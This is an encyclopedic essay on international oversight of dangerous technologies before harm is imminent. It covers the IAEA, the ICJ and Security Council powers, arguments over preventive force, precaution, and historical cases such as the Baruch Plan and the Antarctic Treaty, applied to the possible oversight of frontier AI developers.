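# International oversight of dangerous technology before harm is imminent

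## What is preventive oversight, and how does it differ from a response to a crisis?

International oversight of dangerous technology means that states give a common body the task of examining, and sometimes restraining, those who develop technology that could do grave harm across borders. States have practised or attempted it longest with nuclear energy, toxic chemicals and disease agents. In recent years governments, researchers and some AI companies have asked whether a similar body should watch the organisations that train the most capable AI models.

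International oversight of a dangerous technology is preventive when it reaches the developer, which may be a state or a company, before the technology has caused harm and before harm is imminent. Harm is imminent when it is about to happen and there is no time left for other measures. Preventive oversight uses civilian tools: inspections, accounts of materials, hearings and court orders. A developer that would rather not be overseen is called a reluctant party.

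Most of the relevant experience comes from three international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants under a treaty in force since 1997. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), also in The Hague, is the main court of the United Nations and decides legal disputes between states.

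### Prevention and pre-emption

Lawyers distinguish pre-emption, which responds to an attack that is about to come, from prevention, which targets a capability that might lead to an attack later. They drew the distinction to settle when a state may strike first. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, a force loyal to Britain crossed into the United States, set fire to the steamboat *Caroline*, which had carried supplies to the rebels, and sent it over Niagara Falls. When Britain pleaded self-defence, Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that the plea holds only if the necessity is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate, and if the force used goes no further than the necessity requires. Britain accepted the test, the Nuremberg Tribunal repeated it after the Second World War, and most international lawyers still start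 from it.

The Charter of the United Nations forbids force between states but preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In June 2025, Israel and, some days later, the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, reviving the dispute over whether a state may use force before it is attacked. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as reported by Middle East Eye, describes three positions: a state may use force against anticipated future threats, or only against imminent attacks, or only once an attack has occurred. He says most international lawyers find the first of these, preventive force, untenable. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, reached a similar view in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. He saw no agreement that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon and no open sign that it was preparing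 to use one, and negotiations were still going on when the bombing began.

Some commentators disagree. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israel's strikes on Iran as a lawful response to an imminent attack. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* concedes that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argues that Israel and Iran were already at war, so the strikes were an escalation that needed no new self-defence justification.

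Part of the dispute is over what "imminent" means. On one reading, an attack can be imminent even if it is not close in time, as long as a strike now is the last feasible chance to avert it. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, this reading requires that the adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attacking and that no alternative short of force remains. Its analysis found no public evidence that either condition was met in June 2025. Oversight matters to the second condition because an alternative to force plainly exists while inspectors have access and diplomats are talking. Where nobody has access, a government that fears the worst can more easily claim that its last chance has come.

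Preventive oversight, like preventive war, takes place while the danger is still distant. But a mistaken bombing kills people, while a mistaken inspection takes up the developer's time and perhaps exposes some of its secrets.

### Four responses on a time line

Oversight is one of several things that states can do about a dangerous technology, and the options become available at different moments.

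| Response | When it comes | What sets it off | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing oversight | Continuously, from before any crisis | Only the mandate that states have agreed | An inspectorate or court |
| Sanctions | Once suspicion has hardened, before or after harm | A conclusion that a state threatens the peace or has broken a rule | The UN Security Council, or states on their own |
| Pre-emptive force | Just before an attack | An imminent attack and no other means of averting it | The threatened state |
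| Liability | After harm | Proof of damage and of responsibility for it | Courts and tribunals |

Under standing oversight, inspectors visit all parties, compliant or not, without having to accuse any of them, because all accepted visits when they joined. Sanctions, by contrast, require someone to make a case against a particular state, and the evidence may well have to come from inspectors who were already there.

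Liability, by contrast, can draw on good evidence but comes only after the harm. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), Lubin makes this objection to the law of state responsibility and international criminal law. He focuses on the design of military technology, including AI. Engineers build legal interpretations and value judgements into software years before a war, and soldiers later act on its output. A court that looks only at the battlefield will have trouble tracing the result back to the people who made those choices. Lubin therefore wants lawyers to scrutinise arms development, the positioning of forces, intelligence work and military training in peacetime.

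His remedy is less precise than his diagnosis. He acknowledges that "just preparation for war", the idea he wants to bring into law, has no settled meaning, and that it might take the form of new treaties in some fields and new interpretations of old rules in others. The complaint about liability also needs a qualification, since the prospect of paying damages can make a developer careful in advance, but only if the harm leaves somebody able to sue and the developer is able to pay.

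### Finding out, judging and stopping

An oversight body can find out what a developer is doing, judge whether the work breaks a rule, and stop it if so. Few bodies do all three, and existing ones are much better at investigating and judging than at stopping the work.

The IAEA's role is mostly to find out whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its measures for checking this are called safeguards. Its Statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, gives inspectors access to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board decides by a simple majority, with no veto, whether there has been a breach. If it finds one, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members,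 the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

After that, the Agency has few measures left. The Board can curtail the Agency's assistance to the offending state, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that members suspend the state's rights. A state that wants a weapon and doesn't need the Agency's help loses little from these measures. On 12 June 2025 the Agency found Iran in violation of its non-proliferation obligations, as Just Security recounts, and Israel attacked Iran that same night. The inspectors had done their job, but the Statute gave them no power to close an enrichment plant, and governments decided what happened next.

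Courts mostly judge disputes. The International Court of Justice, for example, has no standing inspectorate and relies largely on the evidence that the parties bring. In 1986 it held that the United States had broken international law, including by arming the contra rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines off Nicaraguan ports. It ruled that the United States had to stop and pay reparation, but the United States refused. Article 94 of the United Nations Charter obliges a state to comply with the Court's judgment in any case to which it is a party. If the state does not comply, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which may enforce the judgment "if it deems necessary". Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

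### Consent, and the exception to it

Most of these limits exist because there is no world government to impose inspectors or judges, so their power has to come from the states they will inspect or judge.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The IAEA applies safeguards to its own projects, and to other activities at the request of a state or the parties to an arrangement. Many states have made such requests because of bargaining and pressure. The IAEA's Statute requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states. Members may withdraw from the Agency by written notice, but they remain bound by obligations they took on for particular Agency projects.

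Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but that alone gives the Court no power over any dispute. Article 36 of the Statute (see Tomuschat's 2019 commentary) limits the Court to cases that the parties refer to it and matters that the UN Charter or a treaty specially provides for, unless a state has declared in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory. The ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains that a state that makes this declaration may sue any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and agrees to appear before the Court when one of them sues it.

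The Court's "compulsory" jurisdiction is not fully compulsory, because a state can withdraw its acceptance. The United Nations' list of declarations marks those of Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador as ended or expired. Poland withdrew its 1996 acceptance in July 2024 and replaced it with a new one that took effect the following January, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States ended its acceptance while the Nicaragua case was still before the Court. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

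International oversight reaches companies less directly than it reaches states. Only states can be parties to a dispute before the ICJ, and the encyclopedia article *Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists corporations among those excluded. Inspectors do enter private factories and reactors, but their right to do so comes from an agreement with the host government, which then requires the company to admit them through a law or a licence condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires each member state to extend the treaty's prohibitions to persons on its territory through its own law. An international body that wanted to examine an AI company would likewise have to go through the company's home state or a state where the company needs to do business.

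The main exception to consent is the Security Council. Article 39 of the United Nations Charter empowers it to determine that a threat to the peace exists and to decide how to respond. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. Every UN member has agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. A state cannot refuse on the grounds that the matter is domestic, because the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not block enforcement measures.

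Article 39 of the UN Charter does not require a threat to be imminent, so the Security Council can act early. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, a general measure that required every state to adopt laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, whether or not it had joined a treaty on them. In principle the Council could order inspections of a dangerous technology on the same basis.

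The veto limits what the Security Council can impose. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any one of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not from votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII, which includes Articles 39 and 41. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. This limit is close to decisive for AI, because most frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models, are in the United States or China. The Council might impose oversight on a smaller country over its government's objections, but it could not do so on the United States or China.

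### Why the timing is hard

Even states willing to consent have to decide when, and the right moment is hard to find. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to redirect because few people depend on it and little money has been invested in it, but nobody can yet show convincingly what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, jobs, armies and daily habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. An early British Royal Commission thought its most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

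Stopping a developer on weak evidence is disruptive, and hard to defend if the fear proves wrong. Inspecting its work is less disruptive, so states can begin while the evidence is thin, and what the inspectors learn can later help states decide whether to restrain the developer or leave it alone. This is probably the best practical argument for setting up an inspectorate well before anyone agrees on prohibitions.

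Preventive oversight is difficult because inspectors need a mandate that tells them what to look for, and states write it when they know least about the technology. A mandate based on the Royal Commission on motor cars, for example, would have had inspectors measure the dust that cars raised. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. The founders of the IAEA made some provision for this in its Statute, which put a general review of its terms on the agenda of the fifth annual conference after the Statute took effect. But an amendment needs a two-thirds vote at the conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, and a member unwilling to accept it may leave.

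## What justifies restraining a developer that has harmed no one?

Even an inspection needs a justification when the developer has harmed no one. Philosophers have mostly studied the hardest case, preventive war. Their arguments are also relevant to inspections and court rulings, because several objections to preventive war are objections to its violence and do not apply to peaceful measures.

### A proposal for accountable preventive force

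*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, is one of the most developed defences of preventive force. Published a year after the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation, it starts from the human rights of all persons rather than from national security. Buchanan and Keohane accept that preventive force may sometimes be right, and that waiting for certainty can make a threat harder to avert. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but averting the threat would have been easier in 1936.

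What worries Buchanan and Keohane is that governments may be wrong about a distant threat, or lie about it. Their proposal therefore makes governments answer for what they claim:

1. A state that wants to use preventive force puts its evidence to the Security Council. The wrong it expects must be a grave one, involving sudden and massive violations of human rights.
2. As a condition of authorisation, it enters into a contract with a diverse group of states and agrees in advance to a later review.
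3. After the action, an impartial body judges whether each side's earlier statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Whichever side proves wrong pays a penalty. An intervener without a good case owes compensation and loses much of its say over any territory it occupies. If the intervener was right, the states that stood aside may have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.
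5. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. A permanent member might also veto the reviewers' findings. To prevent this, the Security Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

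The scheme's most original feature is that it penalises wrongful inaction as well as wrongful action. But the review is less conclusive than the penalties require. Investigators can establish afterwards whether a government had a weapon, but not whether it would have used it, and a successful intervention removes any chance of finding out. The prospect of having to pay could also deter a small state from voicing honest doubts about the evidence.

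Buchanan and Keohane later turned against the coalition of democracies. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, an article about humanitarian crises and coups, they observe that democratic leaders answer to their own voters and may discount the harm to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them. Buchanan and Keohane came to prefer consent given in advance. An elected government would name the states that may intervene if violence overwhelms or overthrows it, and could revoke the permission at will. Such consent is much closer to how states accept inspectors.

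### The case against preventive war

A year after the original proposal, the philosopher Steven Lee replied in the same journal with *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). He argues that good procedure cannot make up for a missing moral ground. An attacker is open to defensive force because he is causing harm, but a state whose aggression is only expected has not yet caused any. Lee holds that anyone who defends preventive force must explain how such a state could already be morally liable to attack, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not. He also notes that force is seldom a last resort when the aggression has not begun. The body that would review the case beforehand is also not a court, so its approval would give the intervener no legal cover.

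According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), Buchanan later answered that timing matters less than Lee supposes. Buchanan sees no reason in principle why a state that may forestall an imminent attack may not also forestall a later one, provided that the other party is wrongfully imposing a dire risk. This answers Lee only if someone can tell which states are wrongfully imposing such a risk.

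In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011), the legal philosopher Matthew Lister says that Buchanan assumes the knowledge problem is solved and then asks whether the remaining objections stand. A government that wants a war has an incentive to get the answer wrong and to withhold some of what it knows, and several governments conferring may reason no better than one. Civilian deaths, however, are almost certain even in a "pinpoint" attack. Buchanan replies that his critics treat today's incentives as fixed, when accountability might change them. Nobody can test this, because no institution exists to impose that accountability.

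Banta tries to break the deadlock by asking what happens after the war. He imagines a version of the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the scheme is in force, the evidence of weapons and terrorist links is firm, much of the world accepts the coalition as legitimate, and Washington has agreed to the review. Research suggests that an occupation needs about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which in Iraq would have meant more than 500,000. The United States never had even 200,000 there. Announcing a force of the required size would have looked like a plan of conquest, so Banta expects the same undermanned occupation, followed by looting and insurgency. The review would not have helped, because it puts pressure on governments and the resistance came from people living under occupation. He thinks waiting would probably have done less harm, even if it had led to a terrorist attack with Iraqi weapons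 and then a defensive war.

Banta's argument is strong against wars that replace a government, the kind he sets out to test, but weaker against a raid on a single laboratory, which need not lead to an occupation. He also admits a possible exception, taken from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, for a threat so nearly apocalyptic that it outweighs the certain harms of war even when discounted for uncertainty.

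### When the measure is an inspection or a court order

Much of this criticism no longer applies if inspectors go in instead of soldiers. Inspection does not require anyone to occupy a country afterwards. The last-resort condition supports inspection, since it is one of the milder means to try before force. Lister demanded near certainty because military action would kill civilians, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a measure that kills no one.

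Lee's point about liability is a much weaker objection to inspections. Restaurants have to admit hygiene inspectors and banks have to admit auditors because of the kind of business they run, even when nobody suspects the owners of anything. An order to stop work needs more justification because it forbids something the developer was otherwise free to do. The judge should therefore have evidence about that particular project, not just about the kind of technology.

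Mistakes are also easier to undo. A court can lift an order, and national courts have long used compensation to deal with orders that prove unwarranted. In England, a party seeking a temporary injunction must normally promise to compensate the other side if the court later finds that it should not have granted the injunction. Buchanan and Keohane's deposit works in much the same way, and it suits restraints on developers better than it suits war, since money can make up for a few months' delay. But money can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret or restore a developer's lead over rivals that kept working.

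One remaining objection is that oversight can treat states unequally. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept any. Critics made the same complaint about the coalition of democracies, which would have given some states a right to judge others.

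Strong states can also abuse an inspectorate. During the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. A state could call for inspections just to slow a rival down, or treat an adverse finding as permission to bomb it.

Finally, inspecting every developer places most of the burden on developers who have done nothing wrong. Governments can lighten this burden by paying for the inspections, which is fair if the public benefits, but they cannot remove it without ending visits to developers nobody suspects.

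### A worked comparison

How likely a harm has to be before a measure is worthwhile depends on what the measure costs. Let p be the chance that a developer's work causes a grave harm, H the size of that harm, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C the cost of the measure, in the same units as H. The measure pays when

p × r × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (r × H). The numbers in the table are invented, with H set at 1,000.

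| Measure | r | C | Pays when p is above | Net result if p = 1% | Net result if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0.3 | 1 | 0.33% | +2 | +59 |
| Court order suspending work | 0.5 | 20 | 4% | −15 | +80 |
| Military strike | 0.6 | 200 | 33% | −194 | −80 |

The strike removes twice as much of the risk as the inspection, but the probability of harm at which it becomes better than doing nothing is a hundred times higher. Even above that threshold, with these numbers, the strike is better than the inspection only when the probability of harm is above about 66%.

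Governments will disagree about p, especially for a technology with no accident record. If one government puts p at 1% and another at 20%, both should want inspections and reject a strike, though they will disagree about the court order. Inspections can therefore win support from parties with very different estimates of the danger. But a government that puts p at 0.1% will consider even inspections a waste, and a developer has a motive to give a low estimate.

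The other numbers are no more certain. An r of 0.3 assumes that somebody acts on what the inspectors find. If the inspectors can only write reports and r falls to 0.01, the inspection is worthwhile only when p is above 10%. H can distort the result even more. If H is 1,000,000 and everything else is unchanged, the strike becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.033%, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify a war on almost no evidence. McMahan's exception has the same danger. Part of the answer is that C would rise above 200, because wars spread and, as Banta argues, their aftermath can do more harm than the fighting.

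The sum is only part of the answer, because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them or whether they deserve to. Lee objects that a state may not kill people who are not liable to attack, even when the gains would exceed the losses. The sum also leaves out the information gained from a measure. An inspection can correct the estimate of p, whereas a strike may destroy the evidence.

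### Precaution, and the risks of precaution

Sometimes nobody can give a defensible figure for p. Environmental law has a rule for such cases, the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version doesn't specify which measures a government should take.

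A stronger version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued in 1998, says that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. Applied strictly to a new technology, this rule would prevent a developer from proceeding until it had shown that its work was safe.

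The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk of serious harm. It seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and neglect the others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany closed nuclear plants as a precaution, and coal-fired plants made up much of the lost output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year.

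Defenders of the principle have answered by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should guard against the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The last condition is difficult to meet for a ban on a technology that promises large benefits, because the ban harms the people the technology would have helped. It is much easier to meet for inspection, since the work can continue and little of the benefit is lost. Sunstein's objection is therefore stronger against a ban than against inspection.

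### Duties that apply during development

The arguments from preventive war, cost-benefit analysis and precaution all depend on predicting harm. A legal duty that applied during development would instead justify restraining a developer that had breached it, even if it had harmed no one, because the breach itself would be a wrong. States already owe each other a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, which courts have applied mainly to environmental damage. Lubin wants international law to recognise similar duties for states preparing for war in peacetime.

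Lubin illustrates the problem with an invented drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it on data from combat in open country, but the armed forces use it in a city. The software marks people repairing rooftop antennas or clearing debris as suspicious, and it raises so many alerts that the officers who should check them start approving strikes on incomplete information. Lubin asks whether the state, or even individuals, should already be responsible at the design stage.

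Present law seldom restrains a developer that has harmed no one. A state breaches an obligation only if it was bound by that obligation when it acted, and most of the laws of war apply only once fighting has begun. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and international criminal law has rarely been applied to companies.

Some duties under the laws of war apply in peacetime. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to check whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare would be lawful. The Protocol has 174 parties, but Lubin points out that the United States, India, Iran and Israel are not among them, and that only a handful of states have publicly acknowledged conducting these reviews. States must also teach their soldiers the laws of war, though the treaties give little guidance on how. Lubin reads the Protocol's duty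 of "constant care" for civilians as covering peacetime intelligence work too, but he concedes that this is a progressive interpretation of a text written before data protection was a common concern.

Roger Wertheimer, a philosopher whom Lubin quotes, suspects that writers in this field start with the rules they want and then present them as principles of just war. His suspicion seems fair for a broad duty of "just preparation", since Lubin leaves open what that duty would require. It is less convincing for weapons reviews, which involve a definite question that an engineer could act on.

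Such duties would partly answer Lee, since a breach is a present wrong rather than an expected one. A breach would justify an order to correct the work, but not an attack. The duties would also leave gaps. Article 36 covers weapons and ways of fighting, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a general-purpose AI model for civilian customers unless armed forces adopt the model. The state that acquires a weapon also conducts the review itself and has no duty to share the result.

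## Has international oversight ever been agreed before a disaster?

States have agreed on international oversight before a disaster a handful of times, nearly always for something that no powerful state badly wanted yet. When the great powers did want a technology, as with the atomic bomb in 1946, they failed to agree on how to oversee it.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, prepared an American position with help from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

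The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could prevent countries from making bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors visiting national plants would have to judge what a government intended. The consultants preferred international ownership. If only an international body may run a uranium mine or refinery, finding a national one is enough to show a breach, whatever its purpose.

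*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this would have worked. An Atomic Development Authority would own and operate all mining, refining and production of the materials that can sustain a chain reaction, and would run reactors and laboratories. Countries could keep power stations and peaceful research if the Authority licensed and inspected them, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in phases, but would not stop its atomic work before the Authority existed.

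The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the scheme broke down, each side would have some of the plants on its own territory, so no state would be much worse off for having joined. Denatured fuel, however, is not technically possible, although experts of the time believed it was. National power stations would therefore have been more dangerous than the consultants thought.

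### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

The Baruch Plan left mining and refining to private industry. It threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no permanent member could shield itself. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States would have revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away. Henry Wallace,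 the US secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own law. One UN committee would handle the exchange of information and another would handle compliance, and the veto would stay.

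In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan also needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so the other delegations took the abstentions as a refusal.

### Why the plan failed

The American terms are the most obvious explanation, but some mattered much more than others. Delegates and newspapers argued mostly about the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it made little difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be deciding whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would not settle that. The order of the steps mattered more, because it determined who would be exposed if the scheme collapsed halfway. It was also harder to fix, because any order required one side to go first and the two governments disagreed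 about how much each step was worth.

Another explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb and would have refused any terms that denied it to him. The attacks on Japan led him to speed up the Soviet project. Work continued throughout the negotiations, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians believe Moscow proposed the Gromyko plan for propaganda, without expecting Washington to accept it, and perhaps also to learn about the American programme.

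The American government was not much more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda too. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and most expected to keep their lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, later compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been about right when they warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

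Fear of inspection probably explains more than either side's terms do. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown foreigners much of the Soviet Union's military and industrial weakness. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally that inspections revealing enough to catch a cheat may also help an attacker.

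This fear is hard to separate from Stalin's wish for a bomb, since a government secretly building one would object to inspectors anyway. Later events help a little to distinguish the two. In 1955, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Four years later the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in Antarctica, where it had little to hide. So the objection outlasted the secret bomb project and seems to have depended on what the inspectors might see.

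Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was enough to defeat the plan, and that better-informed policymaking would not have prevented this. They caution that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one, so any account of how Stalin would have answered a fairer offer is partly guesswork.

The Baruch Plan came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so it could only prevent further bombs. The shock of that destruction, soon after a terrible war, is much of the reason governments discussed such a radical plan at all. An attempt made before the bombings had got almost nowhere. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was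 a security risk. Agreement should have been easier in 1944, when there was no stockpile to give up, but secrecy kept nearly everyone who might have supported it from knowing that the problem existed.

Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the plan with influencing later nuclear safeguards. But the IAEA inspects dangerous plants that states and companies own, rather than owning the plants itself. Oppenheimer's group had considered that arrangement too weak.

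### Antarctica

In the 1950s, rivalry over Antarctica could have led to a conflict. Seven countries claimed parts of it, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to do so, and the US Navy had sent more than 4,000 men there in 1946–47, partly to train for war in polar conditions. In December 1959 twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty.

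The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, military manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Countries with territorial claims kept them but agreed to freeze them, so nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each of the main parties appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may enter stations, examine equipment, and board ships and aircraft at the places where these unload. The host has no right to refuse. The parties inspect one another, without an international inspectorate. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964.

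Few inspectors have rights as broad as those the two superpowers granted each other in Antarctica during the Cold War. But neither had a base there that it wanted to hide. Each mostly wanted to stop the other from building one, and a treaty let them do that while giving up little. They reached similar agreements in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971, which keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the ocean floor, where neither had stationed any.

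Mining was harder to agree on because some governments thought it might be profitable. In 1988, before anyone was mining in Antarctica, the Antarctic Treaty's members adopted a convention that would have let an international commission license mining under environmental conditions. Australia and France then refused to join, so the convention never took effect, and in 1991 the parties banned mining altogether in a protocol signed in Madrid. There had been no Antarctic mining disaster, but two spills in early 1989 had shown what such a disaster might look like and helped to turn opinion against mining. An Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled much more oil in Alaska.

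### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Armies had not yet used lasers to blind soldiers on any scale. The closest precedent dated from 1868, when a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding bullets before their armies had used them widely in war.

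The laser weapons were close to use. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable one for sale, and the United States was developing several systems that could damage eyes. Sweden and Switzerland had been calling for a ban since 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military officers to study the effects. Doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina because they had treated people injured in accidents, so the harm was easier to establish in advance than it is for most new technologies.

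The Pentagon opposed a ban for years, then changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. It did not have to give up much. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. They also have many other ways to put a soldier out of action.

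The protocol does not forbid states to develop or stockpile the weapons, and it has no outside inspectors and no procedure for checking compliance. It is therefore a poor example of oversight, though it is a good one of a rule agreed before a disaster.

### The deep seabed

The ocean floor is the broadest case of licensing in advance. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that technically advanced states might divide up the seabed for minerals and military use. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind. It also created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, to "organize, regulate, and control" mining there (quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026).

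A company that wants to explore the Area needs the sponsorship of a member state and a contract with the Authority. The contract gives it the sole right to explore a site, but mining requires further approval. The Convention also entitles the Authority to inspect any installation used for these activities. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has not authorised any mining. It has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

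The industrial countries gave up the chance to mine on a first-come, first-served basis. That chance had looked valuable in the 1970s, when several consortia were testing equipment to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal-bearing rock found on parts of the seabed. The United States refused to sign the Convention in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules. Metal prices then fell and commercial interest faded. A 1994 agreement removed most of the rules the industrial countries disliked, and the Authority began work that year. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the Convention.

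The International Seabed Authority has been working on a Mining Code since 2000. The Authority has rules for exploring three kinds of mineral deposit but none for mining them. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave members two years to finish the mining rules. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the talks continued.

### The American challenge since 2025

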